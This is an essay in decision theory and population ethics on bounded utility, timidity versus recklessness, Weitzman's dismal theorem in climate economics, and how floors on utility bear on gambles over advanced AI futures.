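Beckstead and Thomas imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999 and nothing otherwise. Next he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Each swap multiplies the years by 10 and lowers the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket that gives 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than one in 10^21, and they die that night.

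Each swap looks like a bargain, but the whole series looks like a disaster. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- Timidity: for some payoff, a slight fall in its probability is so bad that no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for it. This is true however strictly we define "slight".
- Recklessness: for any sure payoff, however good, and any probability, however tiny, that probability of some larger payoff is better.
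- Non-transitivity: A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

If a ranking is not timid, the devil can start from any sure payoff and always find a swap that slightly lowers the probability of the payoff but makes the ticket better. He can repeat this until the probability is as low as he likes. If the ranking is also transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, so the ranking is reckless.

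Beckstead and Thomas mostly set non-transitivity aside, although they accept that their argument could make someone more confident in it.

A ranking by expected value is timid exactly when value has an upper bound. Let getting nothing have value 0. If value has no upper bound, the break-even rule makes any chance of winning worth taking when the prize is large enough, so the ranking is reckless. If value does have an upper bound, let M be the lowest number it never exceeds. Some payoff x is worth more than 0.999 × M, while a 0.999 chance of any payoff is worth at most 0.999 × M. Keeping x for certain is therefore better than swapping it for a 0.999 chance of any other payoff. The same reasoning works for smaller falls in probability, so the ranking is timid.

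For example, let t more years of life be worth t/(t + 100), which never exceeds 1. The first five swaps raise the expected value from 0.0099 to 0.99402. The sixth would lower it to 0.99392, so the person stops with a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years. They would refuse the sixth swap no matter how many years the devil offered.

### What timidity costs

Declining a sixth swap may seem sensible when one already has 100,000 years, but less so when the payoff is other people's lives and even the original payoff is unlikely.

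Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. Suppose we could modify it to save 10,000 people instead, but with a 1% chance that the mechanism fails after a win and saves only 999. That is surely an improvement. A second modification saves 100,000 people, or 998 if the mechanism fails. After a thousand such modifications, a win saves 10^1,003 people if the mechanism works and nobody if it fails. If every step is an improvement, a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people is better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000. Someone who is timid about these lives has to reject one of the steps, even though it saves ten times as many people if the mechanism works and only one fewer in the unlikely case that it fails.

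Timidity also makes choices depend on events that nobody involved can affect. Francis, in *Summary*, a short account of Beckstead and Thomas's paper, describes a case with a rescuer in a distant galaxy. To put numbers on it, let the value of saving x lives be x/(x + 100), and let the stranger have a 99.4% chance of saving 100,000 people whatever we do. We have two plans:

- Plan A has a 0.1% chance of saving 100,000 people, and works only in cases where the stranger fails.
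- Plan B saves a trillion people in exactly the cases where the stranger succeeds.

In the universe as a whole, plan A leads to a 99.5% chance of saving 100,000 people, worth about 0.994006. Plan B leads to a 99.4% chance of saving slightly more than a trillion, worth just under 0.994. So A is better, and would still be better however many more people B saved. Yet if we count only our own contribution, B has almost a thousand times A's chance of success and would save ten million times as many people. If the stranger had never tried, B would be worth about 0.994 and A about 0.001.

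Philosophers call an older version of this complaint the Egyptology objection. Jefferson McMahan in 1981 and Derek Parfit in 1984 raised it against the view that a population is better when its average welfare is higher. On that view, having a child is good only if it raises the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. To judge that, prospective parents would need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

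Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, applies the objection to bounded utility. Suppose a world with x million good lives has utility x/(1 + x), and we can either add one million good lives for certain or take a 60% chance of adding three million. If there are no other good lives, the sure option adds 0.5 expected utility and the gamble adds 0.45, so we should take the sure option. If there were already nine million good lives in ancient Egypt, the sure option adds about 0.009 and the gamble about 0.014, so we should take the gamble because of people who died thousands of years ago.

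Those who reject bounds have a similar problem, so this argument against bounds is weaker than it looks. The general principle behind the objection, which Russell (2021) calls Separability, is that adding the same distant events to two options never changes which is better. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* shows that Separability contradicts stochastic dominance if the number of happy lives is all that matters.

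Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* gives a simple version of the conflict. Option H lets us play the St Petersburg game if a coin lands heads, and option T lets us play it if the coin lands tails. The two are equally good. H is then added to each, as something that happens far away. H plus H has a 1/2 chance of 0, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. T plus H has the same chances of 4, 8 and so on, but a 1/2 chance of 2 instead of 0. T plus H is therefore better by stochastic dominance, so adding the same distant gamble to two equally good options has made one better than the other.

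Russell concludes that we should trust our intuitions about distant events less. A weaker principle, restricted to gambles with finitely many outcomes, would still support the argument against timidity, but he isn't sure why anyone would accept it without the general one. Wilkinson concedes that the argument fails as originally stated but argues that a more careful version succeeds.

Russell also describes a bounded view that satisfies Separability. It assigns separate bounded utilities to nearby and distant events, then adds them. The Egyptians' lives no longer affect our choices, because they count toward a different limit. But once the distant utility is close to its limit, nothing that happens far away can make up for a large loss nearby. It is also strange that location matters in its own right on this view.

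Another worry is that timid people will be far too cautious at ordinary odds. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, 10^10 more happy years already bring a person extremely close to the limit. A coin toss decides whether the person gets those years or an hour of misery. Someone offers to raise the prize to 10^80 years in exchange for one more second of misery if the person loses. The person has to refuse, because the extra years are worth less to them than avoiding that second.

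An upper limit on value doesn't even stop people from pursuing long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't rule out that earlier generations hid a terrible past. If the past was good, the world's value is already near the limit, so benefits to everyone alive add little. It may then be better to help a few people in a way that works only if the past was terrible.

### The same deals with suffering

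Beckstead and Thomas say that the argument also works for losses. Suppose someone faces a year of suffering for certain, and the devil offers to lower its probability by 0.1% if they accept ten times as many years. They should presumably refuse. The devil then makes the same kind of offer about the 10 years, the 100 years, and so on. If every swap makes things worse, a year of suffering for certain is better than a one in 10^21 chance of 10^50,000 years.

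This preference is negatively reckless. Someone is negatively reckless if, for any finite loss and any probability, they would accept that loss for certain to avoid that probability of some greater loss. Someone is negatively timid if they sometimes accept an arbitrarily large increase in a loss in exchange for a slight fall in its probability. Someone who maximizes expected value is negatively timid exactly when their value function has a floor, and negatively reckless exactly when it has none.

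Suppose utility has a floor, with t years of suffering having utility −t/(t + 100), the mirror image of the earlier curve. The person rejects the first five swaps and accepts the sixth. Facing a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years of suffering, they will accept any swap that lowers the chance to 99.4%, however long the suffering would then last.

Beckstead and Thomas are "especially skeptical of claims that value is bounded below", because further years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad. Many people could believe that the ten-thousandth year of happiness adds less than the first, but it is much harder to accept that the ten-thousandth year of agony hardly counts.

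A floor on utility can also represent an attitude to risk rather than a limit on how bad outcomes can be. But as Beckstead and Thomas point out, the attitude would have to be extreme risk seeking about terrible outcomes. In a mirror image of the coin toss, heads brings 10^10 years of suffering and tails brings an hour of pleasure. Someone sufficiently close to the floor would accept 10^80 years of suffering on heads for an extra second of pleasure on tails. Being too cautious about wonderful outcomes seems a much smaller fault.

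The Egyptology objection is also more troubling when applied to suffering. Suppose x million lives of suffering have utility −x/(1 + x). Preventing a million such lives is worth 0.5 if they would be the only ones, but only 0.009 if nine million Egyptians already lived that way. If we measure happiness on a separate scale, a benefit worth 0.1 would justify causing a million such lives in the second case but not in the first.

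### Limiting only the good

An asymmetric bound limits the good but not the bad, and each half has some appeal. Beckstead and Thomas cite Bernard Williams for a classic 1973 defense of the view that the value of more happy years is limited, though they are skeptical of it. Karl Popper wrote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that suffering and happiness are not morally symmetrical, and that suffering makes a direct appeal for help that happiness does not. Magnus Vinding, in *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), prioritizes reducing suffering, especially extreme suffering, over creating happiness.

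Parfit examines an asymmetric bound in chapter 18 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He was trying to avoid what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. One way to avoid it is to limit how much value the number of lives can add in any one period. Parfit thought no such limit was plausible for suffering, since one more person in agony is just as bad however many others are in agony.

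The combination leads to what Parfit called the Absurd Conclusion. Suppose an enormous number of people will live, nearly all of them very well, but one in every ten billion will have a disease that makes life not worth living. They could all live in the same century or be spread over many centuries. To put illustrative numbers on this, let there be 10^15 people, including 100,000 with the disease. Each life with the disease counts as −1, and all the good lives in a century together count for at most 1,000. If everyone lives in the same century, the total is at most

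1,000 − 100,000 = −99,000.

If they instead live over 100,000 centuries, with ten billion people in each, and the good lives in each century are worth 500, the total is

100,000 × (500 − 1) = 49,900,000.

The same lives are a catastrophe in one case and a triumph in the other, and the only difference is when people live.

The absurdity comes from having a separate limit for each century, much as Russell's model has separate limits for near and far. If we applied one limit to the whole of history instead, dates would no longer matter. But with the same numbers, any civilization with more than about ten trillion people over its history would be worse than no civilization, even if all but one in ten billion of them flourished. The number of good lives in ancient Egypt would also matter again, because those lives would already have used up some of the limit.

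Someone who thinks happiness can never make up for another person's agony can consistently accept that both of Parfit's futures are bad. But they then have to give up the idea that a civilization in which nearly everyone flourishes would be good.

### Adding up goods and bads

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes two ways for a bounded view to combine goods, such as flourishing lives, with bads, such as lives of suffering. Separate aggregation adds up the goods and applies a bounded function to the total, does the same for the bads, and combines the two results. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods and applies a single function to the difference.

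The two methods can rank outcomes differently. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare an outcome with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to an outcome with 5 units of good and no bad. If x units count as x/(1 + x), with a minus sign for bads, separate aggregation gives

10/11 − 1/2 ≈ 0.41 for the first and 5/6 ≈ 0.83 for the second.

Joint aggregation gives 9/10 = 0.9 for the first outcome and again 0.83 for the second, so it ranks the first, which has the larger surplus of goods, higher. Separate aggregation ranks the second higher because it has no bads.

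They argue that any meaningful floor is implausible under either method. Under separate aggregation, a world with 999 units of bad and no good has a utility of −0.999, so adding more bads can lower it by at most 0.001. Adding a hundredth of a unit of good raises it by almost 0.01. On this view, adding any amount of suffering is therefore worthwhile if it brings that small good.

Joint aggregation avoids this result, because the extra bads would far outnumber the extra good and lower the balance. But it runs into trouble with gambles. Start from a balance of −999, again with a utility of −0.999. Consider a gamble with a 50% chance of adding a vast amount of further suffering and a 50% chance of adding enough good to bring the balance to zero. Its expected utility is at least

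0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0 = −0.5,

so the view recommends taking it, however vast the further suffering would be.

The first argument seems stronger. It involves no risk, so nobody can dismiss the result as an attitude to gambling, and it is hard to believe that existing suffering makes vast further suffering almost harmless. The second is a version of negative timidity, which someone who accepts a floor because of the axioms will already expect in some form. They might also reply that people in a nearly hopeless situation are right to gamble on escape. That reply is more convincing when the same people stand to gain and lose than when the further suffering would fall on others.

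Both arguments apply only near the floor. If the floor is low enough, they concern worlds far worse than any we know of, and someone could accept strange verdicts about those. But a floor that low also does less to limit the risks we should refuse. The word "meaningful" therefore matters in Moorhouse and MacAskill's claim, because a floor closer to outcomes we might actually face protects us more from being reckless but has worse implications.

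Moorhouse and MacAskill think that removing the lower bound doesn't solve the problems with joint aggregation. On this view, if a million galaxies of flourishing exactly balance a million galaxies full of suffering, the universe is no better than extinction. Adding one flourishing society around a single star would then make the universe nearly as good as possible, if that society on its own would be close to the upper limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that such a tiny change in the balance could matter so much.

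They suggest that separate aggregation without a meaningful floor is perhaps the least implausible kind of bounded view. This asymmetric bound is extremely demanding about suffering. Suppose a good society around one star already gets more than halfway to the upper limit. Even if people filled every star system we can reach with good lives, a single star's worth of suffering would cancel at least half of the achievable value. If suffering has no limit, a somewhat larger amount would make the whole future worse than extinction.

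The effect of a bound also depends on what it applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, our actions probably change the total so little, proportionally, that utility is practically linear over the range we can affect, and the bound would hardly influence our choices. If it applies only to the difference humanity makes, it can matter more, but Moorhouse and MacAskill note that such views violate stochastic dominance.

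Suppose a coin toss will leave the world at 0 on heads or 10 on tails if we do nothing. Option A adds 4 in either case, so the world ends at 4 or 14. Option B adds 15 on heads and subtracts 5 on tails, so the world ends at 15 or 5. B is better for the world because it gives an even chance of 5 or 15 instead of 4 or 14. But suppose we value only our own contribution, with a gain of x worth x/(1 + x) and a loss of x worth −x. A then has an expected value of 0.8 and B about −2.03, so we choose A.

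### Risks that an asymmetric bound leaves in place

An asymmetric bound has no floor, so it is negatively reckless under expected utility. Russell calls this Negative Fanaticism and considers it natural, though not logically required, to hold it together with the corresponding view about gains. Someone can therefore consistently refuse the devil's later swaps and still accept a year of suffering to avoid a tiny chance of suffering for vastly longer.

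Defenders can point out that milder forms of this are ordinary caution. Russell describes a woman with a slight cough who misses her mother's birthday party because her grandfather will be there and she might have COVID-19. She is probably giving up the party for nothing, but it still seems right to stay away. Wilkinson adds that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment he cites, some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that the intuitions against sacrificing sure goods for tiny chances are untenable in full generality.

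These replies make negative recklessness easier to accept, but they don't solve the practical problems it creates. An asymmetric bound on its own still doesn't protect against Yudkowsky's mugger. Infinite losses make the problem worse. If any chance of some finite loss is worse than a given sure loss, the same chance of infinite suffering is presumably worse too, so it is worth accepting any finite loss to avoid that chance. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who keep spending nearly everything on searching for an infinite good that they are almost certain is impossible. An asymmetric bound would prevent this, but it could lead the same people to spend nearly everything on preventing an infinite hell.

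A view that limits the good but not the bad still conflicts with dominance, since Christiano's weak proof needs only a sequence of ever greater losses. Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar result without assuming expected utility. Their construction, adapted to losses, starts with any loss x0. Negative recklessness guarantees a loss x1 such that a 1/2 chance of x1 is worse than x0 for certain, then a loss x2 such that a 1/4 chance of x2 is worse than x1 for certain, and so on. Suppose a gamble gives x1 with probability 1/2, x2 with probability 1/4, x3 with probability 1/8, and so on. This gamble is at least as bad as a 1/4 chance of x2 and nothing otherwise, so it is worse than x1 for certain. By the same reasoning, it is worse than x2, x3 and every other loss it could lead to.

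Defenders of an asymmetric bound can refuse to rank infinite gambles like this one. They can also argue, as Beckstead and Thomas suggest on behalf of reckless views generally, that intuitions are unreliable when payoffs grow beyond anything we can imagine. But their view still faces such conflicts, which limiting both the good and the bad avoids.

Perhaps the most disturbing implication concerns extinction. Set the utility of extinction at 0 and that of the best future at 1, and suppose that some terrible future has utility −1,000,000,000. If survival brings a one in a million chance of that future, its expected utility is at most about

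1 − 1,000 = −999,

even if every other possibility is the best one. By the break-even rule, without a floor some possible future gives this result at any probability. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that joint aggregation views with an upper limit may therefore favor extinction if their floor is very low or missing. Separate aggregation gives the same result in this calculation.

R. N. Smart raised a similar objection to Popper in 1958, arguing that a ruler who cared only about minimizing suffering would have a duty to kill everyone painlessly. Simon Knutsson replies in "The World Destruction Argument" (2019) that ordinary utilitarianism has a comparable problem, because it would require killing everyone if this allowed happier beings to replace them. Suffering-focused writers, including Vinding, also argue that violent attempts to cause extinction would probably backfire and would destroy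 cooperation with people who have other values. These are good reasons not to attempt it, but on views that limit the good but not the bad, a painless end would still be better than a tiny risk of a sufficiently terrible future.

A floor may not avoid this conclusion either. If the worst future has a utility of −1,000,000,000, the calculation above is the same. A floor does ensure that survival is better when the worst outcome is improbable enough, provided that the other possibilities are good enough.

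Beckstead and Thomas show that it can be difficult for someone torn between a floor and an asymmetric bound to compromise. Suppose that a person, and every theory of value the person takes seriously, ranks finite gambles by expected utility. Suppose also that whenever all the theories agree that one option is at least as good as another, the person weakly prefers it, and strictly prefers it if any theory ranks it higher. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the person's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with every weight positive.

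A person might give weight 0.99 to a theory on which x units of suffering have utility −x/(1 + x), and weight 0.01 to a theory on which they have utility −x. The weighted sum for a million units is about −10,001, and it has no floor as x grows. Even slight credence in a theory without a floor removes the floor from the person's own preferences, unless other theories cancel the effect. Beckstead and Thomas take this as a possible reason to doubt that expected utility is the right way to handle uncertainty about values. They mention the alternative of following the single theory one finds most likely, which would let a person who thinks a floor more likely than not keep it.

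## Choosing the level of the floor: what the climate-economics debate showed

Someone who accepts a floor on utility still has to decide where to put it. Economists ran into this problem when they studied climate change, because their usual utility function has no floor. The function does have a ceiling, like the ethical views that limit the good but not the bad, but economists chose it largely because it is familiar and easy to work with.

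### Why the usual function has no floor

Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's level. Constant-relative-risk-aversion utility, or CRRA utility, is

U(c) = c^(1 − η) / (1 − η),

where η measures aversion to risk. When η is exactly 1, the logarithm of c takes the place of this formula. "Constant" means that people feel the same way about gambling a given percentage of their consumption however rich they are. The parameter also fixes how quickly extra consumption loses value. With η = 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved.

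Utility has a floor of zero and no upper limit when η is below 1, and an upper limit of zero and no floor when η is above 1. With η = 2, for example, utility is −1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. It is −1 today, −2 at half of today's consumption and −100 at 1% of it, and it falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Even unlimited consumption would only raise utility from −1 to 0, a gain no larger than the loss from halving today's consumption.

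### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked what this function implies when people don't know how likely the worst outcomes are. In the model, people learn about future consumption from a finite number of observations. Suppose the logarithm of consumption follows a bell curve. If people knew the curve's spread, very low consumption would be so improbable that expected utility would be finite. But they have to estimate the spread, and allowing for error in the estimate turns the bell curve into a Student-t curve. This curve has fat tails, meaning that probability falls much more slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

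With utility −1/c, the expected loss is found by multiplying 1/c by the probability density of ln c and adding up the results over all values of ln c. If ln c follows a standard Student-t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, roughly what eleven observations would justify, the product is 0.016 at ln c = −10, 0.25 at −20 and about 130 million at −50. The expected loss is infinite because 1/c grows exponentially as ln c falls, while the probability density shrinks only like a power. With a standard normal distribution, the product is already below 10^−17 at −10 and keeps falling. More observations thin the Student-t tail, but the expected loss stays infinite for any finite number of them.

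Weitzman's "dismal theorem" generalizes this to other curves with an unknown spread. Strictly, the theorem is about how much consumption people should give up now for one sure extra unit in the future. This amount grows without limit as the floor on consumption approaches zero. Weitzman thought the theorem fitted climate change unusually well, and he listed "runaway computer systems" among a few other catastrophes that might call for the same analysis.

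The infinity comes from outcomes that make little sense. At ln c = −50, people consume about 2 × 10^−22 of what they do today, and they would have died long before consumption fell that far. This is a good reason to cut off the utility function at some consumption level above zero.

### A floor from the value of a statistical life

Weitzman stops it at a consumption level D, for death. Below D, utility falls no further. He sets D with the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from how much money people want for taking small risks of dying. If people want an extra 1% of their consumption to accept a one in 10,000 chance of death, the implied value of a life is 1% divided by 1/10,000, or 100 times their consumption. Weitzman calls this multiple λ, and the floor is then

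D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η − 1)).

With η = 2 this simplifies to 1/(1 + λ), so a λ of 100 puts the floor at about 1% of today's consumption and a λ of 1,000 puts it at about 0.1%. With η = 3, a λ of 100 puts it at 7%. At either value of η, a λ of 100 means that falling from today's consumption to the floor loses 100 times as much utility as one more unit of consumption would add at today's marginal utility. The value of a statistical life therefore directly sets the utility loss in the worst outcome.

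A λ of 100 is roughly what studies of individual risks suggest. Weitzman thought the right number for the end of civilization, or of life on Earth, was presumably much higher, and that even for this purpose one could hope for accuracy only to within a factor of ten. That is a large uncertainty. With η = 2, the share of consumption that people should give up to remove a probability q of falling to the floor is

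λq / (1 + λq).

For a risk of 0.5%, this is 33% if λ is 100 and 83% if λ is 1,000.

### How much depends on the floor

A simpler example separates the level of the floor from the steepness of utility above it. Suppose future consumption is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that some safety net raises anything below m to m. With utility −1/c, the outcomes above m contribute ln(1/m) to the expected value of 1/c. The outcomes below m have a total probability of m and a value of 1/m each, so they contribute 1. Subtracting the 1 that 1/c equals today leaves an expected loss of

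ln(1/m).

With η = 3, utility is −1/(2c²), and the same steps give an expected loss of 1/m − 1. With η = 1.5, utility is −2/√c and the expected loss is 2(1 − √m). A small change in today's consumption has the same value under all three functions, so we can compare their losses.

| Floor on consumption | η = 1.5 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.01 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 99 |
| m = 0.0001 | 1.98 | 9.2 | 9,999 |
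| No floor | 2 | Infinite | Infinite |

A floor makes every loss finite, but the size of the loss can still depend heavily on where the floor is set. Lowering the floor a hundredfold barely changes the loss when η is 1.5, doubles it when η is 2, and multiplies it by about 100 when η is 3.

Losses in utility can exaggerate the floor's effect on choices, though. With η = 3, people would give up nearly all their consumption to avoid this gamble with either floor (93% if m is 0.01, 99.3% if m is 0.0001). The floor matters more when the gamble is unlikely. If there is a 1% chance of facing it, and consumption otherwise stays at today's level, they would give up 42% if m is 0.01 and 93% if m is 0.0001. With η = 2, the corresponding figures are 4% and 8%.

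Computer simulations can easily miss this. With η = 3 and m = 0.0001, half of the expected loss in the table comes from the one outcome in 10,000 that reaches the floor. A simulation that samples 1,000 futures at random has a 90% chance of including none that reach the floor. Weitzman therefore wanted climate economists to sample the worst outcomes far more often than their probabilities imply, down to losses of 99% of consumption or more.

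### Objections about policy and probabilities

*On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) sorts objections to the theorem by whether they concern its relevance to policy, its probabilities or its utility function. Only objections to the utility function bear directly on the floor, but the others matter because we might not need a floor if they succeed.

Horowitz and Lange, and separately Larry Karp, objected that an infinite value for the first extra unit of future consumption doesn't justify giving up everything. Suppose future consumption will be zero with probability 1% and otherwise the same as today's, and that we can move consumption to the future with certainty. With η = 2 and no discounting of the future, the first unit moved is infinitely valuable, but the best amount to move is only about 13% of today's consumption, because more is worth much less once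 people in the bad case have something to live on.

Millner replies that nobody can transfer consumption to the far future with certainty, least of all by cutting emissions. More realistically, a policy only makes extreme warming less likely. Suppose that the probability density of warming T falls like T^−g for large T, and that consumption falls like T^−γ. Expected utility is then finite only if

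g > 1 + γ(η − 1).

The DICE model, which the economist William Nordhaus developed to study climate policy, has γ = 2, and one theoretical account of warming gives g = 2. With those values, η has to be below 1.5 for the expected loss to be finite. If η is 2, the expected loss stays infinite under any policy that doesn't make the tail thinner.

Nordhaus (2010) makes a related objection in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*. If no policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, they add the same loss under every policy, and so give no reason to prefer one policy to another. This is correct for those outcomes, but it doesn't apply to catastrophes that policy could make more or less likely.

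Nordhaus also disputes the probabilities. He argues that evidence about ancient climates puts an upper limit on how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide, and that the distribution of past collapses in consumption doesn't have fat enough tails to produce an infinite loss. He points out that fat tails alone don't guarantee an infinite expected loss. If the density of consumption near zero behaves like c^k, expected utility is finite whenever η is below k + 2. The uniform example above has k = 0, which is why it needed no floor when η was 1.5.

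Millner adds that Weitzman's fat tail depends on how one represents ignorance about the spread, and that another standard method gives a thin tail. The climate also takes longer to reach its final temperature when that temperature is higher, so warming by any given date may have a limit even if eventual warming doesn't. But Millner thinks the usual utility function still has a problem, because if some finite temperature would reduce consumption to zero, any positive probability of reaching it makes the expected loss infinite whenever η is 1 or more.

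That seems to rule out relying on probabilities alone. To avoid the infinity without a floor, we would have to be certain that consumption can't fall to zero. Historical data can't provide that certainty, because no past collapse resembles the outcomes in question. Anthoff and Tol's *Testing the Dismal Theorem* uses a tail-index estimator, which measures how quickly extreme values become rarer. With better estimates, we could learn whether a tail is fat, but not how bad its worst outcome would be.

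### Objections about the utility function

Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that might destroy the Earth and that we could deflect for $10 trillion. Under CRRA utility with η above 1, we should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. He concludes that near-zero consumption is extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replies that Nordhaus is "making my case for me", since Nordhaus uses CRRA utility in his own models. If the function is wrong at the extremes, those models' recommendations also depend on an arbitrary choice. Weitzman agrees that the infinity is easy to remove, but objects that the large number that replaces it depends on the method used to remove it.

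Robert Pindyck found that the choice of cutoff can reverse the usual view that fat-tailed risks are worse than thin-tailed ones. Millner reports that when Pindyck limited how valuable extra consumption could become, some cutoffs made a fat-tailed risk preferable. This can happen because a fat-tailed distribution may make extreme losses more likely but moderate ones less likely. A Student-t curve with three degrees of freedom has a 0.3% chance of a result more than four standard deviations below average, against 0.003% for a bell curve with the same standard deviation. But its chance of a result more than 1.5 standard deviations below average is only 4.0%, against 6.7% for the bell curve. The fat-tailed risk is therefore safer if all results more than 1.5 standard deviations below average are about equally bad.

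Millner prefers a smooth floor to a cutoff. His suggestion, called HARA utility, adds a constant ν to a multiple of consumption, so that the function stays finite at zero. With η = 4 it is

−1 / (ν + c/4)³.

For one fat-tailed risk, he finds that the value of a sure extra unit of future consumption changes by a factor of about 100 million as ν goes from 0.001 to 1. When ν is above 1, its exact value matters little, so he suggests that such values might be a good alternative to CRRA utility.

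The break-even rule gives a reason to doubt this. Under the formula above, the largest chance of zero consumption worth accepting in return for otherwise unlimited consumption is

[ν / (ν + 1/4)]³.

With ν = 0.001 this is about one in 16 million, but it is 51% with ν = 1 and 70% with ν = 2. Few people would accept a more than 50% chance of having nothing, whatever the prize. The results are insensitive to the tail because the function assigns a fairly ordinary loss to total ruin.

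Millner also cites a theorem by Graciela Chichilnisky, which implies that when utility is bounded, sufficiently improbable events can't change which of two policies is better. He takes this to mean that the dismal theorem doesn't matter for choosing policies. But how improbable an event must be depends on the floor. If utility has a range of a million and two policies differ by 0.01 in expected utility, we can safely ignore only events with a probability below about five in a billion, so a one in a million chance of disaster could still change which policy is better.

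Arrow and Priebsch (2014), in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, propose several utility functions that are bounded on both sides, and connect this property to relative risk aversion that increases with consumption. No CRRA function can have both bounds, because η would have to be below 1 for the floor and above 1 for the upper limit. A simple function that does have both is

c / (c + a),

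for which relative risk aversion rises from 0 to 2 as consumption grows. With a = 0.01, it behaves almost exactly like −1/c at today's consumption and levels off as consumption falls toward 1% of that. At exactly 1%, people are indifferent to an even chance of doubling or halving what they have. Below that they would take the gamble, and above it they would refuse. This seems a reasonable description of desperation, but someone still has to choose a.

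### Whose floor it is

Millner shows that a society's average utility can fall without limit even if every individual's utility has a floor. Suppose each person's utility is −1/(0.1 + c)^φ, where c is consumption relative to today's level and φ is higher for more risk-averse people. Suppose also that φ is exponentially distributed across people with a mean of 1. Everyone's utility is finite even at zero consumption. But once consumption drops to about 27% of today's level, the losses of the most risk-averse people grow faster than their numbers shrink, so the average is minus infinity.

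A real population is finite, so its average utility would also be finite, but a few extremely cautious people could dominate it. That happens only if we compare people's utilities without rescaling them. If we rescaled each person's utility so that their worst outcome was 0 and their best was 1, the average would stay between 0 and 1. Therefore, neither the small sums spent on preventing catastrophes nor the most cautious person's fears establish how much society should spend.

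Millner also objects that people can't survive on almost no consumption, so a model of such a collapse has to include deaths. He recommends adding up how far each person's utility lies above some fixed critical level. If population falls in proportion to consumption and average utility is −1/c, the fall in population exactly offsets the fall in average utility, so the total stays finite. The level of the floor then depends partly on how bad it is for people not to exist, which the value of a statistical life doesn't measure.

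### Reporting several floors

Weitzman wanted economists to publish sensitivity analyses with many different assumptions about the extremes, and to admit when the results disagreed. For the floor, this means repeating the calculation at several levels and translating each into a choice that people can judge. With η = 2, the translation looks like this:

| Value of a life, as a multiple of consumption (λ) | Floor on consumption | Largest acceptable chance of the floor, for otherwise unlimited consumption | Share of consumption worth giving up to remove a 0.5% risk |
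|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 1 in 11 | 5% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 in 101 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,001 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,001 | 98% |

The judgments sometimes conflict. Someone might require 1% more consumption to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, which implies a λ of 100, yet refuse a 1 in 200 chance of ruin for unlimited wealth, which implies a λ of at least 199. Changing the floor can't reconcile the two, but raising η might, since the largest acceptable chance of ruin is 1/(1 + (η − 1)λ). With η = 3 and λ = 100, that chance is 1 in 201.

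People may also not need to agree on a floor. Suppose a project would remove the 0.5% risk at a cost of 10% of consumption. With η = 2, the project is worth doing if λ is above about 22, which corresponds to a largest acceptable chance of ruin of 4.3%. Anyone who would refuse a gamble with a 4.3% chance of ruin and unlimited wealth otherwise should therefore support the project, however much lower they think the floor might be.

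## Whether a finite worst case changes decisions about advanced AI

People who disagree about where to put the floor on utility can still agree on what to do, as in the example of a climate project that costs 10% of consumption. We can test whether this also holds for advanced AI by checking whether our choice changes under different views of how good and how bad the future could be.

### Three views of the same futures

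Moorhouse and MacAskill assign illustrative values to four futures: extinction, the worst feasible future, a common-sense utopia, and the best feasible future. The best feasible future is what humanity would get if things went exceptionally well. In a common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people at a time live free and very happy lives with no unnecessary suffering, but civilization stays within the solar system. On every view, they set the value of extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1.

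| Future | Unbounded | Bounded both ways | Bounded only above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The 0.0001 stands for any tiny positive number, and the −10,000 for anything far below −1,000.

On the unbounded view, value grows in proportion to the resources that go to good uses, so a happy society around one star is worth almost nothing compared with a future that fills billions of galaxies. The worst future is only as bad as the best is good, because the same resources limit both. If value is bounded above but not below, the best future is worth much less than its size would suggest, but the badness of the worst future still grows in proportion to the resources used.

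Now suppose we can have the common-sense utopia for certain, or take a gamble that leads to the worst feasible future with probability p and to the best otherwise. The gamble is worth taking in these cases:

- Bounded both ways: 1 − 2p is greater than 0.8, so p is below 10%.
- Bounded only above: 1 − 10,001p is greater than 0.8, so p is below about 1 in 50,000.
- Unbounded: 1 − 2p is greater than 0.0001, so p is just under 50% or lower.

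When the starting point is the utopia, L in the break-even rule is 9 with both bounds, about 50,000 with only an upper bound, and about 1 with neither. The extreme caution comes from limiting the possible gain but not the possible loss. The lack of a lower bound doesn't by itself make people cautious. Someone whose utility has no bounds would take the largest risk of the three, because the possible gain is about as large as the possible loss.

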